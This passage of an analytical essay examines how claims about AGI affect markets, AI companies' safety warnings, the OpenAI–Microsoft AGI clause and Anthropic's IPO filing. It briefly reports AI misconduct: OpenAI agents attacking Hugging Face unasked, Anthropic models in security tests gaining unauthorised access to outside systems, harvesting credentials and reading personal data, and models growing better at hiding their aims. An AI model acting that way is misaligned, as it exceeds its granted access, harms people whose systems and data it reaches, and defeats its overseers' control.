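Investors apparently worried more about who would earn money from AI. If developers could train good models with fewer chips, Nvidia might sell less. If anyone could download a good model, OpenAI might have to charge less. The episode suggests that news of faster progress can lower AI share prices when it also threatens the profits of leading AI companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found a similar split in the bond market, where yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases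 of open ones.

DeepSeek also shows that investors can respond to claims as well as products. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites market commentary that investors reacted partly to claims that the model had been unusually efficient to train. Investors could test R1's answers themselves, but they had to take much more about its cost on trust. These claims may well have helped lower Nvidia's share price, but they were about cost rather than AGI.

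DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen how many users it was attracting and read outside analyses. An event study covering only the first day or two would have wrongly suggested that investors did not care. When another Chinese lab released the model Kimi K3 in 2026, prices reacted almost at once, and shares in its rival Zhipu fell by 35.1 per cent. Other important news arrived during both episodes, so the models may not explain all of these movements.

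### The Citrini report

The best recent example of words moving share prices without a new product is a scenario published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, which studies the economy for investors. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace software engineers, analysts and managers with AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other companies, which then cut costs by buying more AI. Output keeps growing, but workers receive a shrinking share of the income.

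Millions of people saw the report, and American shares fell on 23 February. IBM and the software company Datadog were among those that fell, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the household products maker Clorox rose. The report contained no new model or sales figures. If it caused these changes, a story about very powerful AI moved prices simply because investors read it. That would fit Robert Shiller's view that stories can spread through a market like an epidemic.

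The story pushed the market down, although critics of AI hype usually assume that investors who come to believe in AGI will pay more for shares. That assumption makes sense for companies that might own AGI or sell the chips for it. But companies whose products AGI could replace should lose value, and if there are enough of them, the whole market can fall. Talk of AGI might therefore inflate the shares of a few companies while lowering many others, and neither effect might show up in a study of the S&P 500 as a whole.

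Yields on ordinary 30-year government bonds were also low that week. They reached 4.632 per cent on Friday 27 February, the lowest in the 52 weeks to late November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Under the basic interest-rate test, belief in transformative AI by 2028 should push yields up. But people who expect to lose their jobs to AI have good reason to save more, as in Maresca's second model, which would push yields down. The low yield fits that explanation, though a single week's yield is very weak evidence for it.

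The report may not have caused the fall in share prices. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but his interviewer, David Beckworth, said more cautiously that markets had "allegedly" responded. Tariffs were in the news the same day, and investors were already worried about new AI agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how news about such agents affected shares that month, does not treat 23 February as a separate event because it overlaps so closely with the next day that counting both days would count the same news twice.

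### A study that could isolate AGI claims

A better study would start by listing every public statement by the heads of AI labs, chip makers and cloud companies about when AGI will arrive, timed to the minute. People who had not seen the share prices would then mark the statements in which a speaker gave an earlier date than before. If Huang repeated in September what he had said in March, the study would leave out the repeat, because investors would have learned little from it.

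The researchers would also drop any statement made within a few days of a new model, a financial report or a large chip order. This would remove many of the most famous statements, including Huang's post and Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era". Most of the rest would come from interviews and conferences. The researchers could compare these with other remarks by the same people in the same settings, and with forecasts by academics who own no AI shares. If prices rose as much after the academics' forecasts, investors would be responding to the forecast itself, not just to the speaker's fame.

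Researchers could detect the effect of AGI statements with far fewer statements if they measured price changes over an hour instead of a day. Suppose the statements raise a company's share price by 0.3 per cent on average, and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 per cent a day. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 350 statements with daily prices, but about 55 with hourly prices. They should then follow the shares for several weeks, since a gain that soon disappeared would affect investment less than one that lasted.

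Even this study would miss the effect of claims so familiar that investors already take them for granted. It would also reveal little about private funding, for which an experiment would work better. Researchers could show venture investors the accounts and product plans of an invented AI company, and add a prediction of AGI within three years to half of the copies, chosen at random. If the investors who read the prediction offered more money, the researchers could attribute the difference to the prediction. To learn whether the extra money would add to total investment in AI or come from other AI companies, they would also need to ask the investors what they would otherwise have done with it.

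## Are warnings of catastrophe also a way to sell AI?

Some of the people who say that AGI is near also say that AI could kill everyone. Critics think such warnings can be profitable, even though most companies play down the dangers of their products and an executive who stresses them seems to be speaking against the company's interest. The critics give three explanations.

Critics suggest three ways that warnings of catastrophe could help an AI company commercially. The warnings could make its products seem powerful, since a system capable of wiping out humanity should also be able to do routine office work. They could justify rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small rival can't. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They could also make the company look responsible, and so the natural choice for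 nervous customers and governments. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), the blogger Rod Trent makes all three accusations against Anthropic and says that it uses existential risk as marketing.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel described something similar in 2021, when he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Suppose a writer warns that a social network's algorithms can control what people think. Advertisers would pay a lot for that power, so the writer is repeating the network's own sales pitch, though disapprovingly. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, whereas the critics of 2026 say that AI companies now make the alarming claims themselves.

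The three explanations predict different things. If warnings of danger advertise how powerful AI is, they should attract customers and investors to AI in general. If they are meant to shut out rivals, the company issuing them should be asking for rules that burden its rivals more than itself. If they are meant to make the company look responsible, they should win it business or recruits from its rivals.

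### From June to September

The dispute in June 2026 was mostly about jobs. Jensen Huang called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", and said chief executives who make such claims suffer from a "God complex" and make it harder for the industry to hire. Other critics called Dario Amodei's predictions marketing, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). Amodei told Bloomberg he discussed possible remedies in every interview, but three-second clips on social media made his warnings look like a stunt. He told ABC News that AI could bring growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year and unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent.

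That forecast would alarm workers, but to an employer it could sound like a promise that the product can do people's jobs. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly notes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. Amodei was arguing that political institutions move too slowly, but a salesman could use the same sentence to sell AI. Huang had an interest as well, since Nvidia sells more chips if nobody is frightened into slowing down.

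In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

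The Anthropic CEO's plan to slow AI development had three steps. Each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Their governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. The same day, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call to slow down, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

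Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Trent found the timing "not subtle". But it also fits Amodei's explanation, because Coxon had resigned only days earlier and the attack on Hugging Face was recent. Amodei's change of mind since 2023 can also be read two ways. He writes that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. A critic could reply that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and had much more to gain from slowing everyone down once it was ahead.

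### Investors, the White House and a senator

Most AI shares fell on Monday 14 September, after Amodei's essay. If warnings of danger advertise AI's power, the essay should have helped those shares. 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, reported that Nvidia lost 3.36 per cent of its value, or $176.6 billion, and that the chip-equipment maker ASML lost 7.25 per cent. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 per cent in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

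Nvidia's fall alone proves little. In the earlier example, its shares moved 1.8 times as much as the market, and its daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 per cent. On those figures, a 0.5 per cent fall in the market would explain 0.9 points of the drop. An abnormal return at least as large as the remaining 2.5 points, up or down, would occur on about one ordinary day in five. Nvidia's shares had also lost about 5 per cent in the four trading days before the essay, which were the first four after Huang declared that AGI had arrived.

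Investors had other worries that Monday. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) mentions oil at more than $105 a barrel and market prices that implied an 88 per cent chance of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates that week. But oil and interest rates don't easily explain which shares fell. AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. In morning trading, Alphabet rose by almost 2 per cent, Microsoft by 1.6 per cent and Meta by about 1.4 per cent, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

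Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips and rent out data centres much more than it would hurt hyperscalers. If AI stopped improving, Microsoft and Google could stop building and collect the income from what they already had. Investors therefore seem to have reacted to the proposal to slow down rather than to the danger itself. Luria also doubted that the slowdown was real, because no lab had announced it would stop training models.

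The September prices are evidence against the idea that any talk of danger raises AI shares. But they can't show whether the essay helped Anthropic, which had no listed shares yet.

The White House had not welcomed such warnings. David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Still, the White House soon supported parts of Amodei's plan. He notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

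On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei that he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), his letter accuses Amodei of "panic-inducing commentary" and says that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue.

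Talk of extinction could in theory have little effect on investors, although Moreno assumed that it should put them off and critics of doom marketing assume that it draws them in. If AI kills everyone, money in a savings account will be worth no more than Anthropic shares, so the risk of extinction gives an investor hardly any reason to choose the account. Smaller disasters give investors more reason to avoid the shares. If an Anthropic model helped someone attack a power grid, for example, shareholders would still be alive to bear the cost of the damages.

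### A delay and a jump in the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to improve later ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

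According to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 per cent to $106.45 on the day it delayed its next product, adding about $190 billion to its value. A delay might have been expected to lower the share price, but some in the market thought the safety measures had made investors trust the company more. If they are right, this would be the best evidence yet that a reputation for caution raises a company's value.

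But there were several other reasons for the shares to rise. They had dropped below the offer price the week before, and 정 mentions investors looking for a bargain. Other AI shares rose too, with Alphabet up 7.4 per cent and the memory-chip maker Micron up 6.73 per cent. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption, which investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too short a time to estimate how they normally moved. The essay was already public during early trading, but about half of the rise came later.

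Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company made the announcement amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

### Business models and favourable rules

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, offers a commercial reading of the September essay. He suggests spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. A company about to sell shares might well prefer to tell investors that the race will slow down.

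In the game between North and South, an agreement that made both companies wait would save each the $40 billion it expected to lose in the race, even if neither cared about safety. Labs that sincerely feared a catastrophe would want the same agreement, so a lab's support for it doesn't reveal its motive. For the same reason, competition authorities usually distrust agreements between rivals to slow down. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

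Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. But Karpf thinks every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the new burden would fall mainly on its rivals. Karpf adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman had put off OpenAI's listing until 2027.

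Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would restrain Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to admit supervisors. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, they'll eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the company's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

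This is a good objection to relying on voluntary inspection, although Amodei does want governments to require other labs to admit evaluators too. It is less clear that every proposal helps Anthropic, because a rule's effect depends on how legislators write it. If a law made every AI company pay $20 million a year for audits, Anthropic, with revenue running at $65 billion a year in July, would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $40 million would lose half of it. If the law exempted companies that spend less than $100 million on training a model, the start-up would pay nothing until it spent that much trying to compete with the largest labs.

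A speed limit on AI development could even hurt the leading lab. If Anthropic were six months ahead of its nearest rival and a law made every lab pause for a year on reaching Anthropic's present level, the rival would catch up halfway through Anthropic's pause. On the day the chip shares fell, the analyst Dan Ives wrote that other developers could use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to close the gap. But a law that made every lab wait 60 days after finishing a model would probably leave the labs in the same order, and Anthropic could perhaps spend less to defend its lead.

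### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's October blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the most detailed defence of the people who give the warnings. He says the stories about a corporate plot are clearly false because experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders said the same things before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

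His main evidence on outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72 per cent thought safety research should have higher priority.

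These numbers are hard to explain as marketing, because most respondents had no AI company to promote. They are less useful for measuring the danger. In the previous survey, from 2023, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance varied from about 38 to 51 per cent depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. Worried researchers may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI's dangers. Alexander gives no comparable figure for company employees, so the survey supports his claim that outsiders worry a lot, but not that they worry as much as employees do.

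He also cites two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Yoshua Bengio began campaigning about its risks the same year. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial interest should be equally suspicious of LeCun's reassurance.

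Others gave up money, or risked it, to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. People rarely give up that much to promote a former employer, so this is strong evidence that they meant what they said, though not that they were right. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, while Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. The public also hears mostly from the most alarmed leavers, because someone who resigns over colleagues seeming too anxious has little reason to tell a newspaper.

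Alexander's evidence about company leaders is mostly Amodei's history. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a discussion about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, and others. The record is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

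These events make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger to sell Anthropic's shares. They also weaken part of Karpf's argument, because the September plan closely resembles what Hedley proposed almost four years before Anthropic existed. Amodei could hardly have designed it to protect Anthropic's lead, though OpenAI was a leading lab in 2017 and might have gained from such a coalition.

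The evidence is mixed on whether warning of catastrophe to sell AI would be bad business. The September essay coincided with falls in the shares of Anthropic's suppliers and drew an angry letter from a senator in the governing party. Trent reports LeCun's gibe that the fear-mongering finally paid off when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models. If a company persuades officials that its product is dangerous, they may restrict that product rather than a competitor's.

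On the other hand, Amodei writes in the November essay that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that something similar sometimes happens with customers. His purpose is to make rivals behave better, and it may work. But by his account, Anthropic's reputation for taking danger seriously also wins it scarce engineers and some business, much as the critics say.

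### Sincere warnings can still be selective

Alexander's evidence is strong against the charge that companies made up the danger, but weaker against the charge that they choose which parts to emphasise, because they can do that without saying anything false. Suppose a chief executive sincerely worries about ten risks, three that make her product sound powerful and seven that make it sound unreliable or expensive to insure. If she talks about the three in every interview and leaves the seven to a technical report, the public will get a distorted picture, even though her private emails would show no evidence of lying.

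Amodei's September essay is open to this suspicion because its main example was a failure at Anthropic's largest rival. Quartz had already called his January essay a "positioning statement" as well as an assessment of threats. But in September Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, a detail he could have left out. A fairer test would compare everything Anthropic knew about its models' failures with what Amodei chose to discuss in public.

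People can sincerely support a rule and still benefit from it. An honest doctor may believe that only qualified doctors should treat patients, and licensing may save lives while raising doctors' incomes. A better way to judge whether Anthropic's concern for safety goes beyond its own advantage is to look at what it does when the two conflict.

Anthropic's record so far is mixed. In February 2026, according to Trent, it removed a firm commitment to pause from its safety policy, arguing that less careful labs would take the lead if it slowed down alone. Yet in November it delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there says Anthropic is also moving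 a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. Amodei also wants any federal safety law to let states pass stricter ones in most areas, which could expose Anthropic to rules it had no part in writing.

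## What do companies say about AGI in contracts and securities filings?

A company has more reason to be careful about AGI in a contract or a securities filing than in an interview. A chief executive who makes a wrong prediction usually faces no penalty, but a badly worded contract can cost billions and a misleading prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. If a company made bold claims in public but dropped them wherever a court could hold it liable, that would be some evidence of exaggeration, though not conclusive, because lawyers also delete true statements that they could not prove.

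The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic only partly fits that pattern. OpenAI and Microsoft once made their commercial terms depend on whether OpenAI reached AGI. They dropped the condition a few months before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In its filing, Anthropic was more guarded about human extinction than its staff had been in public, but just as bold about AI that improves itself.

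### The AGI clause

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft limited Microsoft's licence and the other commercial terms to pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls AGI a "hard-to-gauge benchmark" for such a contract.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion of profit, the most its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Bender and Hanna cite this definition as an example of defining AGI to suit one's finances.

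The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. Microsoft made about $102 billion in profit in the year to June 2025 without AGI, mostly by selling software and cloud services. A lab could also build a machine that did every office job and still fail the test because it lost too much money in a price war. But the test made sense as a commercial term, because it stopped OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before the early investors could expect their money, and OpenAI could not meet it just by announcing that it had built AGI.

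While the clause was in force, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because it would have kept its most valuable technology for itself. Microsoft had a reason to deny it, because it had built products on OpenAI's models and would have lost access to the best of them. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), though that covers all their commercial dealings, not just the revenue share. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres, and a disputed declaration could have left a judge to decide what AGI means.

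The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it (iClarified, 2026). Microsoft no longer risked suddenly losing its licence to models and products, which would now run until 2032 even if AGI came first. But its exclusive rights would end when AGI was reached, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

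Two months later they dropped the condition. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* says the company's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed the clause on his blog, took the phrase about technology progress to mean the clause was finished, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reaches the same conclusion.

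| Agreement | Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | What Microsoft loses if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreements | OpenAI's board | Any right to the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | Exclusive rights and its share of later revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Suppose OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, or $200 billion in total. A 20 per cent share of that is $40 billion. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have saved the whole $40 billion by convincing the panel at the start of 2027 that it had built AGI, but doing so would save it nothing under the April 2026 terms.

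When Greg Brockman called GPT-6 Astra the start of the AGI era in September 2026, he did not have to persuade a panel, and Microsoft had no financial reason to contradict him. Critics could fairly say that OpenAI used the term more freely once it had no contractual meaning. But the companies also had an ordinary reason to remove the AGI clause. OpenAI says the new agreement gives both sides more predictability, and few lawyers would want $40 billion to depend on a term that experts define in several ways. The better models of 2026 could also explain why OpenAI waited until September to make the claim.

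For years before April, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI but did not. It may have doubted that it could persuade Microsoft or the panel, or it may have needed Microsoft's computers more than the money. In either case, people at OpenAI could talk about AGI constantly without being ready to make a claim that another company would check.

### What American law requires

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus comes under much stricter rules than an interview. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the document misstated an important fact or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An investor who bought at the offer price of $83 and sued when the shares had fallen to $50 could claim up to $33 a share, unless Anthropic proved that something else had caused the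 fall. She could also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who would have to show that they had checked the document with reasonable care to avoid liability.

Statements in interviews carry legal risk. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, covers anything a company says in connection with the sale of its shares, including posts on social media. It also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. But an investor who sues under it has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

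The law is more lenient about forecasts. Since 1995 companies with listed shares have had a "safe harbour", which protects a forecast if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Congress excluded first sales of shares, so Anthropic could not rely on this protection for the S-1, though it can for new forecasts now that its shares trade. But courts also have an older rule, under which specific warnings beside a forecast can keep it from being misleading. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to fill a first prospectus with detailed warnings, whether or not anyone thinks danger attracts investors.

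Most statements about when AGI will arrive are also opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. A chief executive who tells investors that AGI is two years away while privately expecting ten therefore risks liability, but one who has talked herself into believing the two-year estimate is mostly safe. This means the law does little about motivated belief, which critics could more plausibly allege than lying.

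Courts also ignore "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that it hopes to "bring forth an age of miracles" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An investor who sued because this had not happened would almost certainly lose. By contrast, if a company said its software did 80 per cent of its customers' bookkeeping without human help, a court could check whether that was true. The claim that "AGI has arrived" is closer to puffery, because there is no agreed definition of AGI. This vagueness helps a promoter raise money from investors who expect different things, and it also makes it harder for those investors to sue.

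### How Anthropic describes the danger

Shortly before the filing, many people were curious about how lawyers would disclose the risk of human extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the risk factors section of a prospectus, which lists what could go wrong. In one entry, the company gave no guarantee that its products would not cause civilisation to collapse.

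Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or gave it a great deal of autonomy. It added that this concern exists "within our organization", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

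Anthropic's risk factors are unusually long. They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares technology companies' filings and counts 69,800 words for Anthropic, 50,400 for the next longest and 15,600 for Meta. But much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary risks, such as losing staff or paying for more computing power than customers want.

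SpaceX is a useful comparison because it also sells AI, and its prospectus attributed about 93 per cent of its addressable market to AI. If the law required every AI company to warn investors at such length, SpaceX's section should have been longer. This suggests that Anthropic had some choice about how much to write. Page counts are a crude measure, though, because they do not show how many of SpaceX's 38 pages were about AI or how cautious each company's lawyers were.

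Mowshowitz read the S-1 closely and came away with almost the opposite impression from the journalists. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice", treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as it can.

The wording supports him on extinction. The warning is conditional and gives neither a date nor a probability, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Amodei's September essay described a swarm of agents taking over the internet, but the passage of the filing that Ortutay quotes says only that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

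Anthropic says much more about lesser dangers than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. It told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that work or the training of later models. It said that models were getting better at hiding their aims and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. According to Mills, Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.

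The law probably helps explain this detail. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for warning that security problems might occur when, they alleged, it already knew of one. Since that decision, a company that has had a break-in takes a serious risk if it warns only that break-ins are possible.

### Does the filing support the idea that danger sells?

Anthropic's prospectus is moderate evidence against the view that frightening claims about AI help sell shares. It lists the company's extraordinary hopes for AI among its aims and the possible catastrophes among the risk factors, in much drier language than Amodei's essays. If Anthropic's managers thought that talk of extinction attracted investors, the prospectus was an obvious place for vivid warnings, because investors had it in front of them when deciding whether to buy.

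Anthropic also told investors that public fear of AI could hurt the company. A serious accident with any company's AI could bring a "public backlash" and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. A dispute with the Pentagon was already hurting the company. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then named the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or choose other suppliers.

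Ortutay nonetheless suggests that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and notes that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. Both views could be right, because customers and engineers might value a reputation for caution that shareholders would rather not pay for. Anthropic warned that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to think the company was not living up to that mission.

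But lawyers' caution could explain much of the wording, without any commercial motive. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, had publicly put the risk of extinction at more than 10 per cent. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out before the filing that his estimate put the company in a difficult position. If Anthropic left the danger out, it would be contradicted by Hubinger's public statement, but if it adopted his number, it would have to defend a forecast that nobody knows how to verify. A short, conditional sentence avoids both problems. The lawyers had settled on the phrase by 29 September, when The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported it, six days before Senator Moreno wrote to complain about Amodei's warnings.

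The same caution makes the filing a poor guide to what Anthropic's managers believe, because a good lawyer would want roughly that sentence in it whether Amodei privately put the risk at 25 per cent or 1 per cent.

### AI that builds AI

Anthropic was much less guarded about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In June 2026 it had publicly asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). A company that exaggerated in public might have softened its claims for investors.

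In an amendment to its S-1 on 2 November, Anthropic said that it might soon reach the threshold its safety policy sets for explosive progress driven by AI. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had once failed to notice in time how much its research had sped up, and might do so again. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which translates the passage, adds that Anthropic does not intend to let its model Claude design frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if this becomes technically possible.

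This is the closest the filing comes to claiming that very powerful AI is near. IT之家 notes the sceptics' objection that an S-1 is meant to promote a company as well as inform investors, and a company about to build a self-improving machine sounds like an attractive investment. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such a machine, so it had an incentive to appear close to building one.

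The passage is still stronger evidence than an interview would be. "May soon" is hard to prove false, but Anthropic also said that it had measurements pointing that way, which is a statement of fact. If the measurements did not exist, or pointed the other way, the company would have misled investors in a document for which they can sue without proving intent. A company that only wanted to impress investors would also be unlikely to volunteer that it had failed to notice its own research accelerating. Anthropic's claims on this subject were no more modest in the filing, where it is liable for them, than they had been before. The forecast could still be wrong, and a lab could reach that point and still be some way from a system that does most intellectual work.

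### AI washing

American authorities have punished companies for exaggerating about AI, but not for predicting AGI. The usual charge is "AI washing", or overstating how much AI a product or business uses.

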